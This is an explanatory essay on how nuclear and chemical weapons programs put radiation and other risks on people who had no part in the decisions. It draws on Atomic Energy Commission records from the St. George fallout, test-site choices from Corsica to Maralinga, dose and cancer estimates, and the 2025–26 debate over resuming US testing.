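# Risks borne by people other than the decision-makers in crisis technology programs

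## How a decision can put its risks on other people

A crisis technology program is a state or state-backed effort to build a dangerous technology quickly because of war or rivalry. The nuclear and chemical weapons programs of the Second World War and the Cold War are the main historical examples. The officials who accepted a hazard in these programs were seldom exposed to it themselves. The people exposed were miners, plant workers, soldiers, families living downwind of test sites and colonized populations.

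At a meeting on 23 February 1955, officials responsible for nuclear testing discussed risks that fell on other people. They were three members of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran American nuclear weapons production and testing from 1947 to 1975. The AEC was exploding nuclear devices in the Nevada desert, and its safety criteria allowed tests only in suitable weather. Senator Clinton Anderson had written to the commission after a weather scientist told him that such weather came about one day in twenty-five, and he wondered whether the site was of any use for larger devices. In the transcript, the AEC's *Meeting No. 1062* (1955), Commissioner Willard Libby says that people have to learn to live with the facts of life, and that "part of the facts of life are fallout." The chairman, Lewis Strauss, replies that this is all right, they say, if you don't live next door to it. Commissioner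 Thomas Murray insists that nothing must interfere with the tests. A little later, while describing the usual paths of the debris, Strauss mentions St. George, a town in Utah, "which they apparently always plaster."

Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land of the US National Cancer Institute estimated in American Scientist (2006) that a girl who lived in St. George from her birth in 1951 until 1971 and drank ordinary cow's milk received about 0.3 gray of radiation to her thyroid gland from the Nevada tests. They estimated about a hundredth of that dose for a girl of the same age and habits in Los Angeles, which was usually upwind.

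Strauss, Libby and Murray were decision-makers, which here means people with the authority to start, stop or speed up a program or one of its operations, or to make it safer. The girl in St. George bore an externalized harm, which is harm that a decision causes to people who did not make it.

### The programs

Between 1945 and 1980, five states exploded 504 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, with a combined force of 440 million tons of TNT, according to American Scientist. *The Devastating Consequences of Nuclear Testing* (2023), by the anti-nuclear-weapons campaign groups ICAN and IPPNW Germany, describes the test sites and the people who lived there. The American figures below come from *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2026) and, for the Pacific, from the UN human rights office as quoted in the Tamil Guardian's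 *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026). The count for Semipalatinsk comes from *External radiation dose reconstruction for settlements near the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site*.

| Years | Program | Place and people |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–45 | Chemical weapons of several states at war | Factory workers who made mustard gas and other agents; servicemen in gas trials |
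| July 1945 | First US nuclear test, Trinity | New Mexico |
| 1946–58 | US Pacific tests | Marshall Islands, then under UN trusteeship; 67 tests |
| 1949–62 | Soviet above-ground tests | Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, 111 tests; others at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, on Nenets land |
| 1951–62 | US atmospheric tests at home | Nevada, on traditional Western Shoshone land; 100 tests |
| From 1952 | British tests | Australia, including Aboriginal lands; islands of the central Pacific |
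| 1960–66 | French tests in the Sahara | Algeria; 4 atmospheric and 13 underground tests |
| 1964–80 | Chinese atmospheric tests | Lop Nur, in the Uighur region |
| 1966–96 | French tests in the Pacific | French Polynesia; in the atmosphere until 1974 |

Testing is only the most visible source of risk. The weapons also needed uranium from mines and plutonium from reactors and chemical plants, and producing these materials put people at risk long before any weapon was tested.

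### Fallout, dose and delay

A nuclear explosion vaporizes everything inside its fireball. The rising fireball draws up soil or water, and the wind carries the radioactive debris away. The debris that falls back to earth is called fallout. Large particles settle within a few hundred kilometers, but fine ones can travel around the world, and rain can deposit a heavy patch far from the test. Because fallout depends so much on the weather, circles drawn around a test site on a map are nearly useless for predicting where it will land. When Philippe and colleagues modeled the Trinity explosion using the winds of July 1945, the debris reached 46 states within ten days.

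Fallout on the ground irradiates people from outside the body and also gets into their food. In the United States, the worst route was milk. Iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine, fell on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. The iodine then concentrated in their thyroids. Iodine-131 takes about eight days to lose half its radioactivity, so milk could easily reach homes while it was still contaminated.

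Dose is the radiation energy the body absorbs per kilogram of tissue. It is measured in grays (one joule per kilogram) or, in older American documents, in rads (a hundredth of a gray). Some types of radiation do more damage than others at the same dose, so regulators weight the dose by type and give the result in sieverts or in the older rem (a hundredth of a sievert). Natural sources outside the body deliver about a thousandth of a gray a year, and a whole-body CT scan delivers 15 to 20 thousandths. Four grays to the whole body within a short time kills nearly half of those who receive it, but people survive thyroid doses that would be fatal if spread over the whole body. *Thyroid doses estimated for a cohort of people exposed to fallout* reports that 375 of the 3,183 people studied from villages near Semipalatinsk had thyroid doses above 1 gray.

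At doses too low to make anyone sick at once, the main danger from radiation is cancer, which takes years to appear. Most of what scientists know about the delay comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whom the Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF), a joint Japanese and American institute, and its predecessor have followed since 1950. Extra leukemia cases began to appear about two years after the bombings and peaked at six to eight years. *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025) reports that extra deaths from solid tumors began to appear only after about ten years. The added risk of solid cancer remained after more than 60 years.

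A cancer caused by fallout also looks like any other cancer. Epidemiologists can estimate how many extra cases a population will have, but they can seldom say which cases those are. RERF's *50 Years of Progress* (2025) reports 64 leukemias among atomic bomb survivors with bone marrow doses of 1 gray or more and attributes 57 of them to the bomb, so a doctor who blamed radiation for any one of those cases would usually be right. Among survivors with doses between 0.005 and 0.1 gray there were 63 leukemias, but radiation caused only about 4 of them, and nobody can tell which.

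Most Americans who received fallout and later developed cancer probably did not get it from the tests. Simon, Bouville and Land estimate that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests caused about 49,000 thyroid cancers, with a very wide range of 11,300 to 212,000, compared with some 400,000 that the same people would have had anyway. On the central figure, the tests caused about one case in nine. For external radiation from all fallout, they estimate 22,000 cancers compared with about 60 million otherwise expected, too small an increase for any cancer registry to detect. Estimates of this sort generally rely on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. In the Marshall Islands, by contrast, the same scientists expect 219 extra thyroid cancers compared with 126 without fallout, so a Marshallese patient's thyroid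 cancer is more likely than not to have been caused by the tests.

Genetics may one day help show whether radiation caused a particular person's cancer. Karyadi, Bogdanova and colleagues (2025), in *Distinctive molecular features of radiation-induced thyroid cancers*, sequenced thyroid tumors from people exposed as children to fallout from the 1986 Chornobyl reactor accident. One pattern of broken and rejoined DNA appeared in about half of the tumors at the highest doses and in 4% of tumors from unexposed people in the same regions. This is strong evidence that radiation caused tumors in the high-dose group, but it does not settle the cause of any single tumor, since some tumors in unexposed people have the same pattern.

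The delay also means that compensation and official inquiries come after the decision-makers have gone. In November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had awarded more than $1 billion to newly eligible claimants under the American law on compensation for radiation exposure. A week later Britain's prime minister authorized an inquiry into the health of veterans of the British nuclear tests, which an estimated 22,000 servicemen and servicewomen witnessed (Kirka, 2026, *UK veterans win 40-year battle for inquiry into Cold War nuclear tests*). Strauss died in 1974. The payments and the inquiry may achieve other things, but they came too late to make anyone more careful in 1955.

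### A simple model of precaution

A little arithmetic helps in thinking about all this. Let θ (theta) stand for the share of harm felt: the fraction of total harm, from 0 to 1, that weighs on the decision-maker. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and prevents harm *H*, both in the same units. The decision-maker buys the precaution only if

*c* < θ × *H*.

The cost counts in full, because the delay and the overspent budget land on the decision-maker's own desk. The harm counts only in part.

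In a hypothetical example, three precautions cost 1, 4 and 9 units, and each prevents 10 units of harm, so all three are worth having.

| θ | Harm felt, per precaution | Precautions bought | Total cost | Harm prevented | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | all three | 14 | 30 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 5 | those costing 1 and 4 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each precaution has a break-even point, *c* divided by *H*, and the decision-maker drops it once θ falls to that level. In the example these points are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The decision-maker drops the most expensive precautions first, and society loses little, since moving from θ = 1 to θ = 0.5 reduces net gain by one unit. Nearly all the loss comes at lower values of θ, where the decision-maker drops even the cheap precautions. A program can therefore get most of the benefit without making its leaders feel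 every injury as their own, but it has to keep θ well above zero.

In Nevada, the precaution was mostly to wait for good days. If these had come at random, one in 25, each large shot would have waited 25 days on average while crews and scientists stood by and a rival power worked on its own bombs. War or rivalry raises *c* but not θ.

Several channels can raise θ. The most direct is the decision-maker's own exposure to the harm. According to ICAN and IPPNW Germany, two French ministers were among some 2,000 people watching an underground test in Algeria on 1 May 1962 when a radioactive cloud burst out of the mountain. Risk to the decision-maker's family works in a similar way, for example if their children drink the local milk. Voters can punish an official who harms them, but the Marshall Islanders had no vote in American elections. Courts can make an agency or its officers pay damages,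 though it is hard to win a lawsuit over a cancer that appears after twenty years and cannot be distinguished from any other.

Reputation is the last channel, and it clearly influenced the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). After fallout over St. George in 1953, Commissioner Eugene Zuckert expressed concern about firing a much larger device in Nevada and said that the AEC must be ready to study other sites, partly because of the public's state of mind. Strauss said at the 1955 meeting that he had always been frightened of something that would set the program back with the public. Such fear can lead officials to take precautions against harm, but it can also lead them to keep people from learning of it.

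### What the model cannot show

An unequal distribution of harm does not by itself prove indifference, because officials may believe that the hazard is small. An official who gives harm to others full weight (θ = 1) and thinks a precaution prevents half a unit of harm will act the same as one with θ = 0.05 who knows it prevents ten units, because both count the benefit as half a unit. Telling them apart requires knowing what they believed as well as which precautions they declined, and private records are better evidence of their beliefs than public statements.

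In April 1955, Strauss told reporters that fallout from the Nevada tests had "barely added" to natural radiation, according to a newspaper report, *Dangers from Tests*. He may have sincerely believed this about the average American, and the thyroid estimates for St. George did not yet exist. But a national average can conceal much higher doses in a single town. A thyroid dose of 0.3 gray is about 300 times what natural sources outside the body deliver in a year, and Strauss had already remarked in private on how often St. George was hit by fallout.

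Officials may also think that the program saves more lives than it takes. Libby told colleagues that a move to the Pacific would set the weapons program back a lot. If Libby believed that American bombs were preventing a third world war, then a delay would have seemed to endanger millions, and *c* would have seemed very large. Someone who weighed every life equally could decline the precaution for that reason. Such a belief could be wrong, though, and a weapons official has an interest in holding it.

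Finally, the person who sees the danger may lack the authority to act on it. Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that if the decision were his alone, he would ship the two largest shots of the series to Eniwetok, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. He had instead gone along with the majority. The move would have spared Utah but shifted the hazard to the Pacific. Authority was also divided at a lower level. When another shot in early 1955 threatened slight fallout near St. George, the commission let General Fields decide whether to fire it, but he had to follow safety criteria the commissioners had already approved, which set how much fallout was acceptable.

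## How nuclear test sites were chosen

Planners did much to determine who would bear the harm when they chose a test site. Their written criteria were similar across countries: few people nearby, empty land or sea downwind, steady weather, and ground that the government already owned or could close without a long dispute. Planners also wanted a port, runway or railway within reach, which conflicted with the wish for few people nearby, since places that are easy to reach tend to be populated.

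The criteria seldom mentioned objectors, but planners considered them. During the search for a site for the 1945 Trinity test, General Leslie Groves, the commander of the American bomb project, ruled out any land with a Native American population. Groves later explained in a memoir that Harold Ickes, the secretary of the interior, was in charge of Indian affairs and would have made difficulties. The rule did not help the ranching families who lived around the site in New Mexico, who had no comparable official to object on their behalf.

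### Corsica in 1960

The best-documented rejection of a site is a French case. *The Argentella scandal* (Cooper, 2023) reconstructs it from declassified records of the French presidency and atomic energy commission (CEA), and from reports by police intelligence officers who were watching the protesters.

France exploded its first nuclear bomb in the open air near Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, in February 1960. Newly independent African and Asian states strongly opposed the French tests (O'Driscoll, 2009, *Explosive Challenge*). Before the test, an international protest team in Accra had appealed to President Charles de Gaulle, according to the Press Association's *Protest Team to Invade French Atom Test Site*. Algerians were also fighting a war of independence, and French officials, worried about losing the desert altogether, began to look for somewhere to test underground.

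Three men from France's Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) secretly toured Corsica by car from 18 to 24 January 1960, looking for a site with enough rock to contain an explosion. Of the five places they considered, they preferred the Argentella, an abandoned silver mine. Mont Robbia was the reserve choice because the Rothschild Bank owned land nearby and planned tourism there. They rejected the Girolata peninsula and the Sambuco forest partly because tourists liked them. Streams at Sambuco also emptied into a swamp where radioactive water might collect. They gave no reason for rejecting the harbor town of Galéria.

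The team estimated that fewer than 8,000 people lived within 15 kilometers of the mine. Galéria, with fewer than 700 residents, was 7.5 kilometers away, which the team considered far enough for explosions of 5 to 10 kilotons (a kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT). Explosions could go up to 15 kilotons "if we accept some secondary damage" in Galéria and the small community of Manso, but none in the larger towns of Calvi and Calenzana.

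In March Jacques Mabile, who ran the CEA's mining department, wrote that a move to Corsica might help France with African governments but could cause difficulties with the Corsicans that would delay the work.

On 13 April Pierre Guillaumat, the minister responsible for atomic energy, flew to Corsica with the CEA's high commissioner to tell local officials about the planned underground nuclear tests. One senator said afterwards that the minister had come more to inform than to consult. Guillaumat offered Calvi new roads and a better port and airport, which the mayor compared to promising a child candy. France had not yet exploded a nuclear device underground, but Prime Minister Michel Debré then gave a written assurance that the tests could not endanger any living being. He added that they would take place only between November and April, outside the tourist season.

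A dentist in Calvi argued against testing in Corsica before nearly 300 people in a movie theater. If the tests were dangerous, France should keep them in the Sahara, and if they were safe, it could hold them at Colombey-les-deux-Églises, where de Gaulle had a home. This was a good argument against testing in Corsica, but it did not justify testing in the Sahara, where people also lived.

The protests grew quickly. On 29 April about 1,200 people marched through the rain in Calvi, a town of 1,600. On 3 May a general strike closed the shops of Ajaccio, and roughly 8,000 people marched on the building that housed the prefect, the national government's representative. Two days later 5,000 to 6,000 people gathered in Bastia. Communists did much of the organizing, but conservatives joined in, and the island's mayors and senators took the complaint to Debré in person. Debré answered vaguely, and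 the CEA sent two technicians to plan the tunnels anyway. The protesters threatened to drive to the mine in hundreds of cars. In early June the prefect suggested to Paris that recalling the technicians might calm things down, and the CEA recalled them later that month, though it remains unclear who made the final decision.

France moved its Algerian tests underground to a new site beneath the Hoggar mountains, which it kept using for several years after Algeria became independent in 1962. It then moved testing to two atolls in French Polynesia, where it resumed exploding bombs in the open air.

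### How much the French comparison proves

The Hoggar site is a fairer comparison for Corsica than Reggane is. The Corsican tests would have been underground, and a contained underground explosion is far less dangerous to people nearby than an open-air explosion like those at Reggane. French planners were considering Hoggar at the same time as Corsica, also for underground tests. The tests went ahead at Hoggar, where Cooper notes one serious radiological accident and three further failures of containment.

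Yield and geology complicate the comparison. France wanted a hydrogen bomb, and Mabile had warned in March that larger explosions would need another site whatever happened in Corsica. In 1966 Jean Viard, the CEA's director of testing, said that France had given up the Argentella for reasons "of psychological order" and that the yields possible there were in any case much too low to reconsider it. But the planners already knew about the limit in January, and they still chose the mine, flew in a minister to announce it and put technicians on the ground. The low yield is a good reason for never going back, but it can't account for the timing of the retreat, whereas the protests can.

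A more serious limitation is that France could easily give up Corsica because the Hoggar was available, so the episode is weak evidence of what France would have done without another site. The Corsicans also did not ask France to give up the bomb or to spare the Algerians. In the model above, they raised θ, the share of harm felt by the decision-maker, for harm to Corsicans but not for harm to anyone else.

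In Polynesia, then a French overseas territory with much less influence in Paris, the tests continued until 1996. In a 1966 French opinion poll, 51 percent opposed testing there and about 35 percent supported it. French officials evidently worried less about disapproval from people so far from the tests than about a strike in Ajaccio. Greenpeace, which campaigned against the tests, cites a cross-party French parliamentary committee's June 2025 estimate that they had exposed tens of thousands of people to harmful levels of radiation.

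### Bikini, Enewetak and Nevada

American planners chose their first Pacific test site for an experiment to find out what atomic bombs would do to warships. The Navy needed a sheltered anchorage for a whole fleet, within bomber range of an American base, with predictable winds and a population small enough to move. On 24 January 1946 it announced that it had chosen Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which had 167 people. On 10 February the American military governor asked the islanders whether they would leave for the good of mankind. In March they sailed to Rongerik, an atoll where they could not get enough food, and in 1948 the Navy had to move them again.

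For the next test series, in 1948, the AEC wanted more dry land for its instruments than Bikini offered. It chose Enewetak, noting that the atoll had fewer than 150 inhabitants and hundreds of miles of open sea downwind. The islanders went to Ujelang, a smaller atoll. Their only formal avenue of appeal was the United Nations, which the Marshallese later petitioned.

Each series of nuclear tests in the Pacific required a naval expedition. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had already studied and shelved plans for a site in the United States, but the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 led it to reconsider. AEC staff compared five areas: White Sands in New Mexico, Dugway in Utah, two areas in Nevada, and the North Carolina coast around Pamlico Sound. The Carolina coast had an advantage on fallout because winds there often blow out to sea. But the government already owned a bombing range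 near Las Vegas, with an airfield beside it and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory a short flight away. Scientists who met at Los Alamos in August 1950 accepted that people downwind might receive somewhat more radiation than doctors considered entirely safe. President Harry Truman approved the Nevada site on 18 December 1950, and the first bomb exploded there 40 days later.

Nevada had about 160,000 residents at the time. The test managers tried to keep debris away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles, so they waited for winds that would carry it toward smaller places to the north and east.

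The United States tested much larger bombs in the Pacific than in Nevada. Its atmospheric tests at Pacific sites had a combined yield of about 152.8 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), roughly 145 times the Nevada total of about 1.05 megatons. Some 108 megatons of the Pacific total were in the Marshall Islands. A defensible reason for the split is that a hydrogen bomb in Nevada would have put far more people at risk than the same bomb on an atoll. Someone who counted every life equally might also have chosen the Pacific, but would have spent a good deal on protecting the few thousand people who lived near the atolls.

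### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, because they had misjudged how one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would behave. The commanders went ahead with the test even though, by the midnight briefing beforehand, the forecast had worsened and winds at some altitudes were blowing toward Rongelap, an inhabited atoll roughly 160 kilometers to the east.

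A white powder began to fall on Rongelap a few hours after the explosion. The atoll held 64 people, and 18 more from the same community were on neighboring Ailinginae. Children played in the powder. People vomited, their skin burned, and later their hair fell out. The Navy evacuated them about two days after the test. By then, those on Rongelap had received nearly 2 grays to the whole body, about half of an often fatal dose. The fallout also reached 28 American servicemen at a weather station, the people of Utrik, farther east, and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat that was outside the declared danger zone.

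The error in predicting Bravo's yield was probably an honest one, and it made the doses much worse. But in 1946 the Navy had moved the people of Rongelap away as a precaution, for bombs with roughly a seven-hundredth of Bravo's force, and in 1954 it left them at home. Moving them again would have required a ship and a few weeks of disruption, which is very little compared with the cost of the test. Distance had replaced evacuation as the safeguard, but 160 kilometers was not enough once the bombs were hundreds of times larger. The islanders went back in 1957 to an atoll that was still contaminated.

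### The British search

Britain first hoped to borrow an American site. When that proved difficult, its scientists drew up their own requirements, which included no one living within 100 miles downwind and room for a dozen explosions. They and Canadian colleagues examined seven places in Canada and preferred Churchill, on Hudson Bay in Manitoba. But Britain wanted to explode its first bomb inside a ship, to study an attack on a harbor, and the water at Churchill was too shallow.

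Britain turned to Australia, whose prime minister, Robert Menzies, agreed readily. The first British bomb exploded at the Monte Bello Islands, off the west coast, in October 1952. Two more followed in 1953 at Emu Field, in the desert of South Australia. Emu was so hard to reach that Britain gave it up and built a permanent site at Maralinga, farther south and close to the transcontinental railway. Britain exploded seven bombs there in 1956 and 1957.

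Australia would not allow hydrogen bomb tests, so in 1955 Britain asked New Zealand for the use of the Kermadec Islands, which were almost uninhabited and some 1,000 kilometers from the New Zealand mainland. Prime Minister Sidney Holland refused because he feared how voters would react. Britain instead chose Malden Island and Christmas Island, its colonies in the central Pacific. A few hundred Gilbertese plantation workers and their families lived on Christmas Island.

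In 1985, three decades after the tests, an Australian Royal Commission found that officials had chosen Maralinga on the false assumption that its traditional Aboriginal owners no longer used the land. People still crossed the prohibited zone, and the authorities assigned only one patrol officer, later two, to find them across hundreds of thousands of square kilometers. The commission also found that officials discouraged and ignored reports of sightings. When Walter MacDougall, the first patrol officer, pressed the matter, the supply ministry's chief scientist complained that MacDougall was putting "a handful of natives" ahead of the British Commonwealth.

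In May 1957 soldiers found a family of four, the Milpuddies, camping beside a crater from one of the previous year's bombs. The commission said the attempts to protect Aboriginal people during the 1956 series showed "ignorance, incompetence and cynicism." It concluded that if nobody had come to harm, that was luck. It accepted that fallout from the first Emu test had passed over people at Wallatinna as a black mist and might have made some of them ill for a time. Nobody had measured their doses, and the commission did not have the evidence to say whether the mist had caused lasting disease.

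### Semipalatinsk and Lop Nur

The Soviet leadership chose the steppe west of Semipalatinsk in 1947. The region's railway and river made building there practical. Villages surrounded the site and a city of more than 100,000 people lay about 150 kilometers away, but Lavrentiy Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the bomb project, treated it as uninhabited. In November 1955, a 1.6-megaton hydrogen bomb brought down buildings well outside the site and killed a small girl and a soldier. The government held its largest tests at Novaya Zemlya, after removing the Nenets families who lived there. Semipalatinsk stayed in use until a mass movement helped close it.

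Soviet advisers proposed that China test its nuclear weapons near the town of Dunhuang, in Gansu province. Zhang Yunyu, the Chinese general in charge, thought the area unsuitable because it was short of water, could take only small bombs, and was too close to Dunhuang, which is famous for its Buddhist cave paintings. In 1959 the government approved a site farther west, near the dry lake of Lop Nur.

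### Whether remoteness alone explains the choices

A simpler explanation, which leaves politics out, is that planners looked for empty places. These were mostly deserts and oceans, and most of them belonged to colonized or Indigenous peoples. French officials defended both Reggane and Polynesia as sparsely populated. They had a point, since no government seriously proposed exploding a megaton bomb near its own capital, and fallout is a good reason not to.

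Emptiness only partly explains how test sites were chosen, because the people with the least power to object did not always live in the emptiest places. The Kermadecs were emptier than Christmas Island, but Britain could not use them because people in New Zealand, 1,000 kilometers away, could vote. Britain also left Emu Field for Maralinga, which was less empty, because Emu Field was too isolated to be convenient. People lived on Bikini until the Navy moved them out. In Corsica, the planners' notes show that they were protecting hotels and a bank's investments before any islander had heard of the project.

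The Nevada tests, however, show that voting rights were not enough to protect people, at least when the voters were few and knew little about the danger. The people of St. George, Utah, were citizens with two senators, yet the Atomic Energy Commission sent fallout over them for years. The Soviet and Chinese cases are little help in judging whether voting rights mattered, because nobody in either country could vote the planners out. The sample is also small, and Britain and France studied American practice, so their choices are not independent evidence.

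Planners seem most likely to have shortlisted sites for their remoteness, then dropped some because of organized objections. They usually had another site on the list.

### Moves to resume testing

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had instructed the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis." Russia had just announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said Trump meant experiments without a nuclear explosion, which the United States already carries out in Nevada. According to the Arms Control Association, which opposes testing, the White House did not confirm this at the time. The United States has observed a voluntary moratorium on explosive tests since 1992.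 In December 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* still left open what policy change, if any, would follow.

In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests to match secret ones that it accuses China and Russia of conducting (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). China called the accusation "outright lies," according to GPS Daily. In August, Yeaw was still defending preparations for explosive testing (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) argues that seismic data do not establish a Chinese test, and adds that the American weapons laboratories see no technical need for one of their own.

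Kimball also cites an internal planning document of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the Nevada site. In it, the agency plans to carry out the president's directive before the end of 2028. That fits an earlier estimate in the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) that preparing a contained underground test would take 36 months or more. But the agency's 2027 budget request had no line for nuclear testing, according to the headline of ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026). The explosion that the NNSA (2026) set off underground in Nevada on 30 September was chemical and was meant to improve detection of other countries' tests. Trump met the Chinese and Russian leaders in November, but the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way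 talks on nuclear risks* (2026) describes only modest agreements.

If the United States resumes nuclear testing, it will almost certainly use the Nevada site, which former energy secretary Ernest Moniz calls the only one suitable today. The New York Times' *Trump's call to resume nuclear testing after decades* describes the site as a "desolate expanse" of desert. It is also about 105 kilometers from Las Vegas, whose metropolitan area now has more than two million people, and is on land that the Western Shoshone claim under an 1863 treaty.

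The Nevada test site's neighbors have more influence now than in 1950. Senator Jacky Rosen and Representative Steven Horsford, both of Nevada, led a letter of protest, as Aversa (2025) reported for a Quaker lobbying group. At a hearing in March 2026, Rosen said that winds could carry fallout as far as Texas. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno replied that no discussion they had taken part in involved atmospheric testing, according to The Washington Times (2026). DiNanno's correction was fair, and the defense bill that the House passed in December 2025 kept a ban on atmospheric tests, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. But underground tests can also release fallout. In December 1970, one in Nevada called Baneberry split the ground above it and sent a radioactive cloud into the air.

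Outsiders may find it hard to judge the precautions. The chair of the board that oversees safety at the Nevada site told Congress in the summer of 2026 that the board could not get unredacted reports or schedules of highly hazardous work there (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*). Experts cited by The New York Times think Russia, at Novaya Zemlya, and China, at Lop Nur, could probably test sooner than the United States. The Uighurs who live around Lop Nur have no senator to raise concerns on their behalf.

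## What people living downwind were told

The Corsicans could fight the plan for their island because a minister had flown in and announced it. People near the American test sites had much less information. Voters, courts and reputation can raise θ, the share of harm felt by a decision-maker, only if someone outside the program knows about the harm. Radiation is invisible, and the cancers it causes take years to appear, so people downwind depended heavily on what officials chose to tell them.

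### Trinity

The Army did not warn people living nearby before it exploded the first nuclear device, in New Mexico, on 16 July 1945. It had soldiers and trucks ready to evacuate them but moved nobody. The nearest air base told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. Ranch families went on drinking rainwater from their roofs and milk from their own cows.

The Army told families living downwind of the Trinity test nothing beforehand because the bomb was a wartime secret. The bombing of Hiroshima made the bomb public 21 days after the test, when about five-sixths of the test's iodine-131 had already decayed, but the Army still gave the families no advice about the fallout.

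*Let Them Drink Milk* (Ortmeyer and Makhijani, 1997) reports that monitors found fallout 200 miles from the explosion. Stafford Warren, the bomb project's chief of radiological safety, advised General Groves to hold future tests at least 150 miles from civilians. St. George is 140 miles from the Nevada test site, according to Time, and Las Vegas is much closer.

In 2020 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the Trinity nuclear test would cause between 80 and 530 thyroid cancers and between 210 and 460 other solid cancers among about 581,000 people who lived in New Mexico in 1945, compared with about 183,000 solid cancers expected in the same people without the test. The ranges are wide partly because few measurements survive from 1945, and the researchers had to ask elderly residents what people used to eat and drink.

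In 2023, Philippe and colleagues released a first version of a study that combined government records with reconstructed weather to map the fallout from Trinity and 93 Nevada tests. Their method is especially useful for Trinity because no national network was collecting fallout in 1945. The maps show what landed on the ground, but estimating doses also requires knowing what people ate. Congress did not add New Mexico's downwinders to the compensation law until 2025.

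### From pasture to thyroid

The most important information officials could have given families downwind was about milk. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Exposure of the American People to Iodine-131 from Nevada Nuclear-Bomb Tests* (1999) gives figures for how iodine gets from pasture to child. A cow takes in iodine from the wide area it grazes, and around 5 percent of what it swallows ends up in its milk. A person's thyroid then takes up about a quarter of the iodine in the milk.

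A one-year-old's thyroid weighs about 2 grams and an adult's about 20, so the same glass of contaminated milk gives the child's thyroid roughly ten times the dose. Children also tend to drink more milk.

According to the 1999 review, only about one in a million of the iodine-131 atoms from the Nevada tests decayed in an American's thyroid. The doses were still significant because the tests released about 150 million curies of iodine-131 (a curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second).

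Milk was also the easiest point at which to interrupt exposure. If radioactive decay were the only loss, the iodine-131 in milk from a contaminated pasture would halve every eight days. A child who avoided fresh milk for the first eight days would then avoid half of the total intake, and one who avoided it for the first *t* days would avoid 1 − 2^(−*t*/8) of it. On a real pasture, wind, rain and new growth also reduce the iodine on the grass. The NCI used a combined half-life of about 4.5 days, which means that avoiding milk for the same period would prevent an even larger share of the intake.

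| Days without fresh milk | Iodine avoided if it only decays | Iodine avoided on a real pasture |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 71% |
| 14 | 70% | 88% |
| 21 | 84% | 96% |
| 28 | 91% | 99% |

These figures leave out the short time iodine takes to pass through the cow, and they apply only if the family stops drinking the milk at once. On a real pasture, a family that stopped two days late would already have taken in about a quarter of the iodine.

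Children could still have drunk milk that was canned or powdered before the test. Farmers could also have kept their cows indoors and fed them stored hay. After the Chornobyl accident, milk from cows kept off pasture had about a tenth as much iodine-131 as milk from grazing cows.

### The Harry test

At about five in the morning on 19 May 1953, the AEC exploded a 32-kiloton device called Harry on a tower in Nevada. The wind shifted and carried the cloud over St. George. *Damned Stupid Old Guinea Pigs* (Good, 2016) describes what Frank Butrico, the radiation monitor in St. George, did that morning. When his readings reached a dangerous level at around nine, he called the test site, got no clear instructions, and went to the mayor. The cloud was passing overhead as they talked. By noon Butrico had showered and changed clothes on the test site's advice, and he later regretted not passing that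 advice on.

According to Good, the AEC's recommendation that all 4,500 residents stay indoors for three hours came that afternoon, after the fallout had peaked. The timing is disputed, and *Atmospheric Atomic Testing in Nevada, Shot Harry, and the Agency of Nature* (Rice, 2023) discusses allegations that the AEC falsified a report about when the warnings went out and how well they worked. Even an earlier warning to stay indoors could not have protected the milk, because the cows were still outside.

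The AEC told Butrico to say that radioactivity was a little above normal but not harmful. In *Atomic Fall Out* (1953), a Cedar City newspaper contrasted the AEC's statement that no fallout levels were hazardous with the request that families stay in their homes, and asked whether radiation builds up in the body.

Some residents later described burns, hair loss and nausea. Fallout particles left on the skin can cause burns and hair loss. The nausea is harder to attribute to radiation, because AEC survey teams estimated whole-body doses in St. George of only a few roentgens, far below the level that usually makes people sick. However, people with a low whole-body dose could still have received a high dose to the thyroid.

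### What the AEC measured in the milk

The AEC's contractors did test milk for fallout. Monitors began collecting samples the day after the test, and scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory worked out how to analyze them. Johnson, McClelland and Skillern reported the results that October in *Monitoring of Cow's Milk for Fresh Fission Products Following an Atomic Detonation* (1953). Monitors in the St. George area had decided not to ask farmers detailed questions about milking, because doing so would show that the test organization was concerned and "alarm an already-worried community." They mostly bought milk in shops instead. Three of the 15 samples came directly from farms, none of them in St. George. But according to Ortmeyer and Makhijani, most people in southwestern Utah got milk from their own cows, and many others bought it from neighbors.

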